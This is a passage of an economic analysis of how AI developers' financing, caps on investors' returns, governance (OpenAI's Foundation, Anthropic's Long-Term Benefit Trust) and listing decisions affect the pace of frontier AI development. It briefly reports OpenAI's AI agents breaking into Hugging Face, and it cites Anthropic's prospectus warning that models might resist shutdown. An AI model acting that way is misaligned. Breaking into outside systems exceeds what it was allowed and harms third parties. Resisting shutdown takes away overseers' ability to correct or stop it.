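Suppliers have some influence over developers, though little of what the FTC found concerns the speed of research. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to offer new models on its partner's cloud as soon as they were available on the developer's own service. Nvidia could send scarce chips first to the companies it has invested in, but Jing says there is no public evidence that it has.

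Sometimes the supplier is a direct competitor. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power in a deal worth $45 billion. Jing suggests that SpaceX may compete less hard with such a valuable customer. But the deal could also speed up the race, because it gives Anthropic computing power it might otherwise have had to wait for and gives SpaceX money to spend on its own models.

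A supplier that owns shares in its customer may also be willing to wait for payment, since it would lose both its stake and its customer in a bankruptcy. Commitments may therefore be less fixed than they look in the contracts, and OpenAI has said it uses phased commitments to cope with uneven demand. OpenAI's computing equipment may also have risen in value. Friar said equipment the company had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what it paid.

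If that is true, a developer that needed more time could rent out its spare computing capacity. The developer in the example would cover its shortfall by subletting 30% of its capacity at cost during the extra six months. This works best for a developer that slows down alone. If every developer stopped training at once, they would all have capacity to rent out, and the price would fall when they most needed the money.

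### The case that delay is cheap

In September 2026 Friar said slower releases of advanced models would not hurt OpenAI's business or revenue growth. She told CNBC that even if development stopped, "the amount of intelligence that's available in the world is massive", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Customers have not yet found uses for much of what existing models can do, so a developer could keep growing by selling the models it already has.

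The example partly supports her. It assumed flat revenue until the new model arrived. If revenue from the existing model rose by $120 million each month, about 3% of its starting level, the shortfall would disappear. But if revenue fell by that amount each month because of a rival's newer model, the shortfall would double to about $18 billion.

Friar's other reason for not worrying was that AI development elsewhere would continue even if OpenAI stopped, according to *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. This points towards the second case, in which one company slows down alone. Rivals that carry on can win the customers it fails to keep, as Anthropic did earlier in the year, so a company seems to lose more by delaying alone than when everyone delays. Friar was also reassuring investors while OpenAI was in talks to raise money, so her confidence isn't strong evidence.

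OpenAI's actions are better evidence. In August 2026 it halted much of its development work for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ynet, Altman said that anyone who thought money would keep OpenAI from stopping did not understand the company. OpenAI also said it had slowed parts of model development and paused some internal training over safety, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). These pauses show that computing bills do not force a developer to train without a break. But a two-week pause would have added only about $1 billion to the example's loss, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a six-month pause.

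Customers may also punish a developer for moving too fast. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) argue in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that businesses and governments tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, so they may demand safer products. OpenAI expected businesses to account for half of its sales by the end of 2026. If an accident would drive those customers away, the need for revenue becomes a reason to test a model properly. That need would do less to discourage dangerous research that customers never see.

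### Does expensive money slow AI down?

If developers depend so heavily on outside money, they should slow down when it becomes expensive. Autumn 2026 is a partial test of this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

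Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Their debts, leases, purchase agreements and guarantees together exceed $4 trillion, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a report on the Bank's findings in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. Unlike shareholders, lenders expect interest on a fixed date, even if a model is late.

Investors became more nervous over the same months. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price. Some private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks, became more selective about data-centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking in its next funding round to $1.25 trillion, 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026) reports.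 That was still almost 50% above its March valuation.

In theory, higher interest rates could either speed up or slow down AI development. They make owners less patient, which raises the hurdle, but a rise of one percentage point a year adds only about 0.25 points with three developers. The effect on computing is probably much larger. Gan assumes that each developer's computing doubles every six months, and developers that could not raise money could not keep that up, even if they wanted to race. Fiona Cincotta, a market analyst at the broker StoneX, said that fewer new data centres could slow Anthropic's development, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

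There was little sign of such a slowdown by early December. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion to fund access to chips in the same month as the sell-off, and the Bank of England expected the industry's need for finance to grow again in 2027. Because of the lag that Friar described, developers paid for much of their current computing years ago, so even a lasting fall in investment would hardly affect the models they are training now. The effects would appear mostly between 2027 and 2029.

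If money ran short, developers with large commitments and no other business would have to cut back first, while Alphabet could carry on. If one of three developers dropped out while the prize stayed the same size, the prize share s would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Gan's hurdle would still fall from 8.3% to 5.0%, so the remaining two would race less hard. But a developer that is short of money may do everything it can to impress investors before it gives up. While OpenAI was missing its revenue targets in early 2026, it cut consumer products but protected the computing power for its next model.

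## Limits on investors' returns and control

Some founders expected outside investors to push them to hurry, so they wrote rules to limit investors' influence. One kind of rule caps investors' returns, so that they gain less if their company wins the AI race. Another leaves returns uncapped but gives investors little or no say in the company's decisions.

### Capping what investors earn

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit and sold stakes in them. Investors including Microsoft agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The windfall clause, a proposal by AI governance researchers, would apply the same idea to a whole industry. Each developer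 would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

In the earlier example, three developers, each with a business worth $100 billion, compete for a prize worth $300 billion, so the winner's owners end up with $400 billion. If every developer's owners could keep at most $200 billion, winning would bring them only $100 billion more than losing. The prize share s would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because the prize would be $100 billion of the $400 billion combined value of the three businesses and the prize. The contest would add 3.75 percentage points to the hurdle instead of 7.5, making the hurdle 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.5% a month. In Gan's calibration, developers with that hurdle spend 8.4% of their computing on research, the takeoff period lasts about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

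Halving the prize share takes a severe cap, one that removes two-thirds of the prize. A windfall clause that took half of the prize would lower s only to one third and the hurdle to 5.75%. Taking a flat percentage of all returns, with or without the prize, would change neither. For example, Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The pledge reduces what they would gain from the prize and what they would keep without it by the same proportion, so s stays at 0.5.

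OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was probably too high to matter much. If Microsoft had the highest multiple, 100 times its investment, its $13.75 billion could have grown to $1.375 trillion before reaching the cap. With Microsoft's stake at 27%, that would have required OpenAI to be worth about $5 trillion, six times its valuation in March 2026. Investors with lower multiples would have reached their limit sooner.

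A cap that does limit owners' returns makes them more cautious. In the earlier accident example, going faster would add 10 units to the value of a company worth 100 and bring a 1% chance of bankruptcy. Owners who could never hold more than 100 would gain nothing from speed and lose 1 on average, so they would refuse. But the money above the cap still goes to somebody. At OpenAI it would have gone to the nonprofit whose directors controlled the company, and directors who wanted it for charitable work would still have had $300 billion to gain.

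### A cap at only one developer

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of capping only one developer, a case Gan does not model. The capped developer's hurdle would start at 4.5%, while its two rivals' would stay at 8.25%. As it fell behind, its chance of winning the prize would shrink, giving it even less reason to hurry. I estimate from Gan's figures that it would end up using 3 to 4% of its computing for research.

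In Gan's closest case, one developer is capped at 5%, and the other two cut their research only from 50% to 44%. The chance of catastrophe is 65%, compared with 49% if all three were capped. The capped developer finishes more than a year after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 15%.

Investors would anticipate limits on their returns and put their money elsewhere. OpenAI said it dropped its capped-profit structure because donations and capped profits could not meet the cost of its research. SoftBank had also made part of its 2025 investment depend on a reorganisation by the end of that year. The reorganisation in October 2025 replaced capped stakes with ordinary shares.

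That spring, Sam Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not when there were several strong ones. The cap's effect on the pace of development is closer to the opposite. A lone developer has no rivals to take the prize from, so the contest term is zero with or without a cap, and the cap only determines who gets the money. A cap can slow a race only when there are rivals, but a developer that adopts one alone will then fall behind.

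An industry-wide clause avoids that problem if enough developers join. The 2021 study of the windfall clause mentioned earlier found that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. In its model, firms care about the chance of disaster as well as the prize, but investors who do not believe in the danger would see only a smaller return from joining.

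### Amoral drift

Limits on investors' control do not change the size of the prize, so the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest stays the same. At most, they can stop impatient investors from imposing their own discount rate, which would lower the hurdle in the earlier table from 13.75% to 8.25%.

The best-known argument for limiting shareholders' power comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the danger "amoral drift". They assume shareholders care about more than money and would rather own a company that does no harm. But shareholders feel responsible for harm only to the extent that their own decision causes it, and in a large listed company one person's shares almost never change the outcome.

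Suppose a buyer offers $10 a share above the market price for a careful company and plans to run it recklessly. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. They might give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were theirs alone, but with one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only $5 in their decision, so they sell. If the others think the same way, the buyer gets the company even though most shareholders disliked the plan.

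Directors who want to keep control have a reason to adopt the reckless but profitable plan before any buyer appears. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe the law requires them to maximise profit for shareholders, so a company can drift from its mission even if nobody tries to buy it. Their remedies include writing the mission into the company's charter, giving founders extra votes, and setting up a board like a charitable foundation's.

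Several of these conditions do not hold at the leading American developers. UA.News reports that Anthropic told investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult. OpenAI has no listed shares, and founders can outvote all other shareholders at Meta and Alphabet. Microsoft has no founder with that power, but buying it would take trillions of dollars.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh its mission against profit without breaching their duty, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess the balance they strike. But shareholders can still elect a new board, and the people the company might harm have no right to sue over that balance. Even Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form alone does not make directors answerable to the public. Some scholars doubt that the form adds much, because courts already give directors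 of ordinary companies wide freedom.

### OpenAI in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and no investor could vote the directors out, but this did not protect the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal of Altman's firing to what it calls superstakeholders, irreplaceable employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits. Investors had been arranging to buy employees' shares when the board fired him. Some pulled out, and some considered marking the shares down to zero. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, employees could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

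Microsoft also had a stake in the profits, and its share price fell when the news broke. It ran the computers OpenAI depended on, and Altman had once said that losing them would paralyse OpenAI's work.

The hurdle can include this kind of pressure. If each month of delay brought a 1% chance that the staff would walk out and leave the company worthless, the funding term c from the previous section would be 1%. Three developers in that position would each have a hurdle 3 points higher, even if their shareholders had no votes.

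The crisis at OpenAI is limited evidence about the pace of AI development. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not announce that it was stopping a model. A former director said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees may have supported Altman out of loyalty or anger at a badly explained decision, as well as for money. A board with full legal power could not dismiss a popular chief executive, but the same employees might have accepted a three-month delay to a release.

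The Harvard Law Review chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, as measured by an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust. But share awards usually pay out over about three years, and some dangers might take longer to appear. Another proposal is cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change, but too few investors may want to buy this debt.

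### What the attorneys general required

In late 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit held a significant stake. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. OpenAI needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities. In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would stay in control.

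Delaware's attorney general published the conditions for not objecting in October 2025, and California agreed similar terms:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power over who sits on the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
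- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, must be outside the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms go further than the rules for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors can trade off safety against profit. State officials can also enforce them, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders suing for more caution.

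The committee's clearest power is over releases, though. OpenAI could train a stronger model and use it internally to speed up research without releasing anything, and the published terms do not list training runs among the things the committee can halt. The Foundation's directors also had the power to dismiss the company's directors, but in October 2025 nearly all of them sat on both boards, so most would have been dismissing themselves.

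The restructuring partly supports the amoral drift argument. Investors removed the limit on their returns, but state officials stopped them from removing the Foundation's control. Hart and Zingales's remedies would have protected neither the limit nor that control unless someone outside the company could enforce them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees elect their own successors and have no financial interest in the company. The Trust fills four of the seven seats on the board, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects.

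Anthropic's management makes most decisions about individual models. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already create most of the risk. This rule is useful in a race because each developer could otherwise use the others' systems to justify its own. In other cases, a board that wanted a delay would have to overrule Amodei or replace him.

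In practice, the Trust has not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026, before the listing. One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have settled a tied vote on a model, though probably not one on his own dismissal.

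Sharma also asks whether a company can afford to use its safeguards, and recommends that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could pay for such a delay. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, eight times what PitchBook's Rolfes estimated in the spring. That leaves Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position than the earlier estimate suggested.

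For years the main worry about the Trust was that investors could abolish it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the Trust's legal advisers wrote, explained that a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew the size of the supermajority, and that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach it. A later reading of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the Trust's powers in the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board.

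The listing changed who holds this power. The first confidential draft of the prospectus had no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a Class F share that gives the founders a majority of the general vote and has no end date. Amazon and Google hold shares without general votes.

Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. How many each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much of their own stock they have pledged to charity. Thezvi concludes that investors can no longer overrule the Trust, but the founders and employees together can.

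If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. According to KSL, Anthropic's board would become staggered after most founders have left, so only some seats would come up for election each year and a buyer would need longer to replace the directors.

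Ordinary shareholders can do very little about this. Sharma reports that they can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year, and that they must stay above 10% until the case ends. At the first day's closing price, that many shares would cost more than $100 billion.

Shareholders with large investments in the company are much more likely to sue trustees who cost them profits than trustees who allow a dangerous but profitable model. The founders' company, the trustees and Anthropic can also enforce the agreement.

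| Arrangement | Who can halt a training run or release | Who can remove them | What ordinary shareholders can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation with one vote per share | Chief executive and board | Shareholders replace the board, and the board replaces the chief executive | The whole board |
| Meta, with ten-vote founder shares | Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and the board | Zuckerberg elects the board that could dismiss him | Nothing that Zuckerberg opposes |
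| Anthropic | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer and board | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the rest | Nothing that the founders oppose |
| OpenAI | Chief executive and board; the Foundation's safety committee can halt releases | The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | No say over directors |

### Whether the structures still bind

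Defenders of these arrangements can point to changes since 2023. State officials can now enforce conditions on OpenAI's Foundation. At Anthropic, employees' extra votes go mostly with shares they have promised to give away, so the staff with the most votes have given up the most profit. Research on European companies owned by foundations also offers some support, since these companies do fairly well commercially and keeping the foundation's directors separate from management seems to protect the mission. By that standard, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a weakness. Anthropic's trustees are separate from management, but their one-year terms give them little time to become attached to the role.

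The separation at Anthropic isn't complete either. In August 2026 a trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The remaining trustees include a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be slower to notice a dangerous training run than bad management.

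Critics also object that founders' votes remove investor pressure without replacing it. Four people can direct Anthropic's controlling share, and no shareholder can dismiss them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has control. The Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 Meta announced a share split that would preserve his control by giving shareholders new stock without votes, and that a shareholder challenged it in court within days.

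Investors do not always want a company to move faster or take more risk. Activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes protected it from their pressure. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times. A rule that removes the influence of all shareholders would also remove that of savers and universal owners who would want a slower pace.

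Founders' control can also make personal motives more important. Anthropic's founders own about 9% of a company worth $1.8 trillion, so an added 1% chance of losing everything has an expected cost to them of about $1.6 billion. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, that cost will fall to about $0.3 billion. If being first were worth $1 billion to them in pride or influence, they would refuse to take that risk to be first today but accept it after the donation, unless they valued the donated shares as highly as their own.

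Founders who own less would also lose less money by slowing down, so the pace of development would depend more on what they believe about the dangers of AI and about their rivals.

In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices even if other companies don't, but will take the other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. Its business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

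## Why owners keep an AI company private or list it

In June 2023 Sam Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI might one day have to make "a very strange decision", and that he did not want stock-market investors to sue him over it (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). He meant that a private company is freer to be careful, but it is also freer to hurry without outsiders noticing. Both freedoms support the claim that the people who own and run an AI company gain by keeping it off the stock exchange.

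The case for keeping an AI company private has four premises. A private company discloses less to rivals and regulators, it does not have to meet the market's expectations every quarter, its founders keep control, and private investors can supply all the money it needs. The premise about control is now the weakest, because founders can write voting rules that stay in force after a listing, as Anthropic's did. The other three were only partly true in 2026.

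### What a prospectus gives away

A company that wants to list must publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks, then report its results every quarter once listed. Anthropic's prospectus ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown" and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

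The commercial details are probably more useful to rivals. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A competitor that can guess who they are could try to win their business. Anthropic also disclosed contracts worth $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and these figures help rivals estimate how much computing power it will have.

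OpenAI has published no such accounts. As Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* points out, anyone comparing the two companies has to rely on press reports, such as The Information's figure of $10 billion for OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026, against $17 billion for Anthropic.

But staying private didn't protect OpenAI from bad news or legal action. On 3 December *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target, and AI shares fell (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). California's attorney general had sued the company in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

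Secrecy also lowers the price owners get when they sell shares, because buyers offer less for what they can't check. In the earlier example, a developer worth $300 billion had to raise $9 billion from investors who valued it at $180 billion, which cost its owners about 0.32% of the company's value for each month of delay. If published accounts had persuaded investors to value the company at $240 billion, the cost would have been about 0.12% a month. With three such developers, the hurdle would fall from 9.2% to 8.6%.

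Quarterly reporting could raise the hurdle. If it led managers to discount the future at 10% a year instead of 3%, the hurdle would rise by 1.75 points, about three times as much as better information lowered it. Economists have tried to measure this pressure in other industries, with mixed results.

### Cash without a listing

Employees of young companies often take part of their pay in shares, and early investors eventually want their money back. For a long time, a company could satisfy both groups only by listing or selling itself to a bigger company.

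Shareholders can also sell existing shares to another investor in a secondary sale, and the company receives none of the money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which one or more buyers offer a fixed price for up to a certain number of shares. Employees and other shareholders then have a few weeks to decide whether to sell.

OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in this way in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the buyers included Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX. In June 2026 Altman announced another sale, at $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

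These sales let a venture fund near its closing date cash out without the company having to list or release anything early.

Private share sales are less reliable than a stock exchange. The company usually decides who may sell, how much and when, and the buyers can withdraw. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt until he returned. If OpenAI had been listed, its share price would probably have fallen, but employees would not have depended on a single deal to sell their shares.

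### How private companies grew so large

American law used to make it harder for growing companies to stay private. Before 1996, a venture fund with more than 100 investors had to accept the kind of regulation that applies to mutual funds. According to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs*, the National Securities Markets Improvement Act removed that limit for funds whose investors are all "qualified purchasers", meaning individuals with at least $5 million in investments or institutions with at least $25 million. Funds could then grow big enough to finance companies that would previously have had to list.

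The JOBS Act of 2012 relaxed a second limit, the number of shareholders of record a private company could have before it had to publish accounts much as a listed company does. The act raised the threshold from 500 shareholders to either 2,000 in total or 500 who are not wealthy enough to count as accredited investors, and it excluded employees who received their shares as pay. A fund generally counts as one shareholder, however many people invest in it.

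Altman expected OpenAI to outgrow even these rules. "We're going to cross all of the shareholder limits and stuff at some point," he said in December 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*).

The number of American IPOs has fallen sharply since the 1990s. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, call the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 a key cause. They argue that founders who can raise money elsewhere have more bargaining power with investors, and use it to stay private because they like being in control. They don't think the decline reflects a problem with the listing process.

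The economists Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz put more weight on the research that modern companies own. It is hard for outsiders to value, and describing it in public can help competitors. A young company that spends heavily on research therefore has little reason to list while private money is plentiful. According to LexBlog, others argue that competition has become too harsh for small listed companies to survive alone, so more of them sell themselves to larger ones. This explanation doesn't fit the leading AI developers, which are too expensive for almost anyone to buy.

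If founders stay private mainly to keep control, they should be more willing to list once they can keep it another way. Anthropic fits this prediction, since its founders went ahead with the listing after adding the special share that gives them a majority of the general vote. But one company can't confirm the theory, and Anthropic also had other reasons to list.

### Is private money enough?

When OpenAI raised $122 billion in a March 2026 funding round, it seemed that an AI developer no longer needed the stock market to raise money. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said the round "blows out of the water even the largest IPO that's ever been done", according to The Straits Times.

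But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the money, and $35 billion of Amazon's part depends on OpenAI listing or reaching artificial general intelligence. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from its listing in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. The figure includes the over-allotment, the extra shares that the banks running an IPO may sell if there is enough demand.

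By then private investors had become harder to persuade. OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The first part of the round raised only about $11 billion, at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so $11 billion would last about three months. On 1 December it was still looking for the rest and had given investors more time to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

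Anthropic therefore raised more than eight times as much in a falling stock market as OpenAI had raised privately. This comparison overstates the advantage of listing, because Anthropic also had healthier finances. Exame puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, including pay in shares, at about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million. Some private investors told the Financial Times that the two companies should not have such similar valuations.

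Anthropic didn't urgently need the money from its listing, thezvi notes, because at the end of June it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised. But that cash and the listing proceeds together cover only about 28% of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, so the rest will have to come from revenue, borrowing or further share sales.

### What else a listing pays for

Listing lets early investors and employees sell their shares to anyone, usually after a waiting period of some months. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that IPOs are "more and more about returning value to private market investors". Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last private round and at about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price. Allowing for the new shares, investors in the private round had a paper gain of nearly 50% before trading began.

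A listed company can also buy a startup with its shares. The startup's owners can look up what the shares are worth and sell them later. A private company can offer shares too, but the sellers have to rely on the price from its last funding round.

A market price matters even more to investors whose own shares are listed. When The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing, SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Stock-market investors often value a company like SoftBank at less than its holdings are worth together, partly because they can't check the value of the private ones. A strategist at Resona Holdings said that an OpenAI listing would narrow this gap. SoftBank therefore had a strong reason to want a listing, but not necessarily to want stronger models sooner.

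The first company to list also "gets to define 'the playing field'", including which measures of success investors use, the IPO adviser Lise Buyer says in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and had more revenue than OpenAI, so it benefits if investors judge AI companies by revenue. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, has argued for instead counting tokens, the units of text that models process. OpenAI charges less per token and, he says, is gaining share.

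Anthropic prepared to list while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said investors would not necessarily react badly to such calls, because the companies weren't promising to stop going public, buying computing power or training models (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). But AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei published his essay, so some investors took it more seriously than Luria did.

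### Why OpenAI waited

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed draft prospectuses confidentially in June 2026. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it, and it doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic said its filing gave it "the option to go public", and OpenAI said nearly the same. Anthropic went public five months later, while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027.

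Sam Altman cites safety as his reason for not listing OpenAI this year. In September he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). At OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, he said that listing during a major change in what models can do might pressure the company to put investors' expectations above safety, according to Mint.

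The other explanation is price. The New York Times reported in June, citing three people involved, that advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". SpaceX's shares had just dropped from a high of $202 to $153, and the advisers doubted that small investors would want another giant listing.

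The price mattered to OpenAI's existing owners because raising $90 billion would mean giving up about 8.3% of the company at a valuation of $1 trillion, but about 9.6% at $850 billion. Altman reportedly owned no shares, so he would not have gained directly from a higher price, though he might have wanted one for his staff, for prestige or for the next funding round.

The timing gives each explanation some support. In 2023, when OpenAI was valued at under $30 billion and a trillion-dollar valuation was not yet under debate, Altman said a listing would limit his freedom. In June 2026 he told staff that progress on self-improving AI might supply "good reasons to be a private company". But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay that month, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The safety alarm he described in September can't have caused that initial preference, although it may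 have turned it into a decision.

Friar's message to staff in August is harder to reconcile with safety as the main reason for delaying the listing. She said OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), so safety wasn't the only thing holding it back.

OpenAI's private valuation passed $1 trillion in November, but the company didn't list. This seems to be only weak evidence against the price explanation, because private investors can negotiate protections that buyers on an exchange don't get, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. A company valued at $1.25 trillion in a private round may therefore be worth less on the public market. Some investors expect OpenAI to accept a lower valuation when it lists, according to Sky News Arabia's *OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار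 دولار*.

OpenAI's decision in the first half of 2027, when it now plans to list, could reveal more about its reasons. If it could get well over $1 trillion but had not settled its main safety problems, waiting would support Altman's account and listing would support the newspaper's. If it had made a convincing safety case but the market offered only $800 billion, listing would support Altman's account and waiting would support the newspaper's. OpenAI could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by publishing now what it must be able to show about its models before it lists. Otherwise almost any date would fit either explanation. Both could also be true, since Altman can worry about pressure from investors and also dislike the price.

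OpenAI may already have some protection from the pressure he describes. Delaware requires the company's directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety, and if that rule still applies after a listing, public investors would have little basis for suing over a pause. They could still sell their shares, which would make the next funding round more expensive.

### Private companies and bold research

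Research companies have a theoretical reason to stay private that is unrelated to safety. In *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private*, Ferreira, Manso and Silva (2012) model a company that must choose between exploiting its existing ideas and exploring new ones. They conclude that it is best to be listed when exploiting and private when exploring.

Outsiders see less of what happens inside a private company, so insiders who get bad news can sell their shares before buyers find out. Insiders therefore lose less when a project fails, which makes bold projects more attractive to them. A listed company's share price rises quickly on good news, so its insiders do better by choosing a conventional project that is likely to show results early, and then selling.

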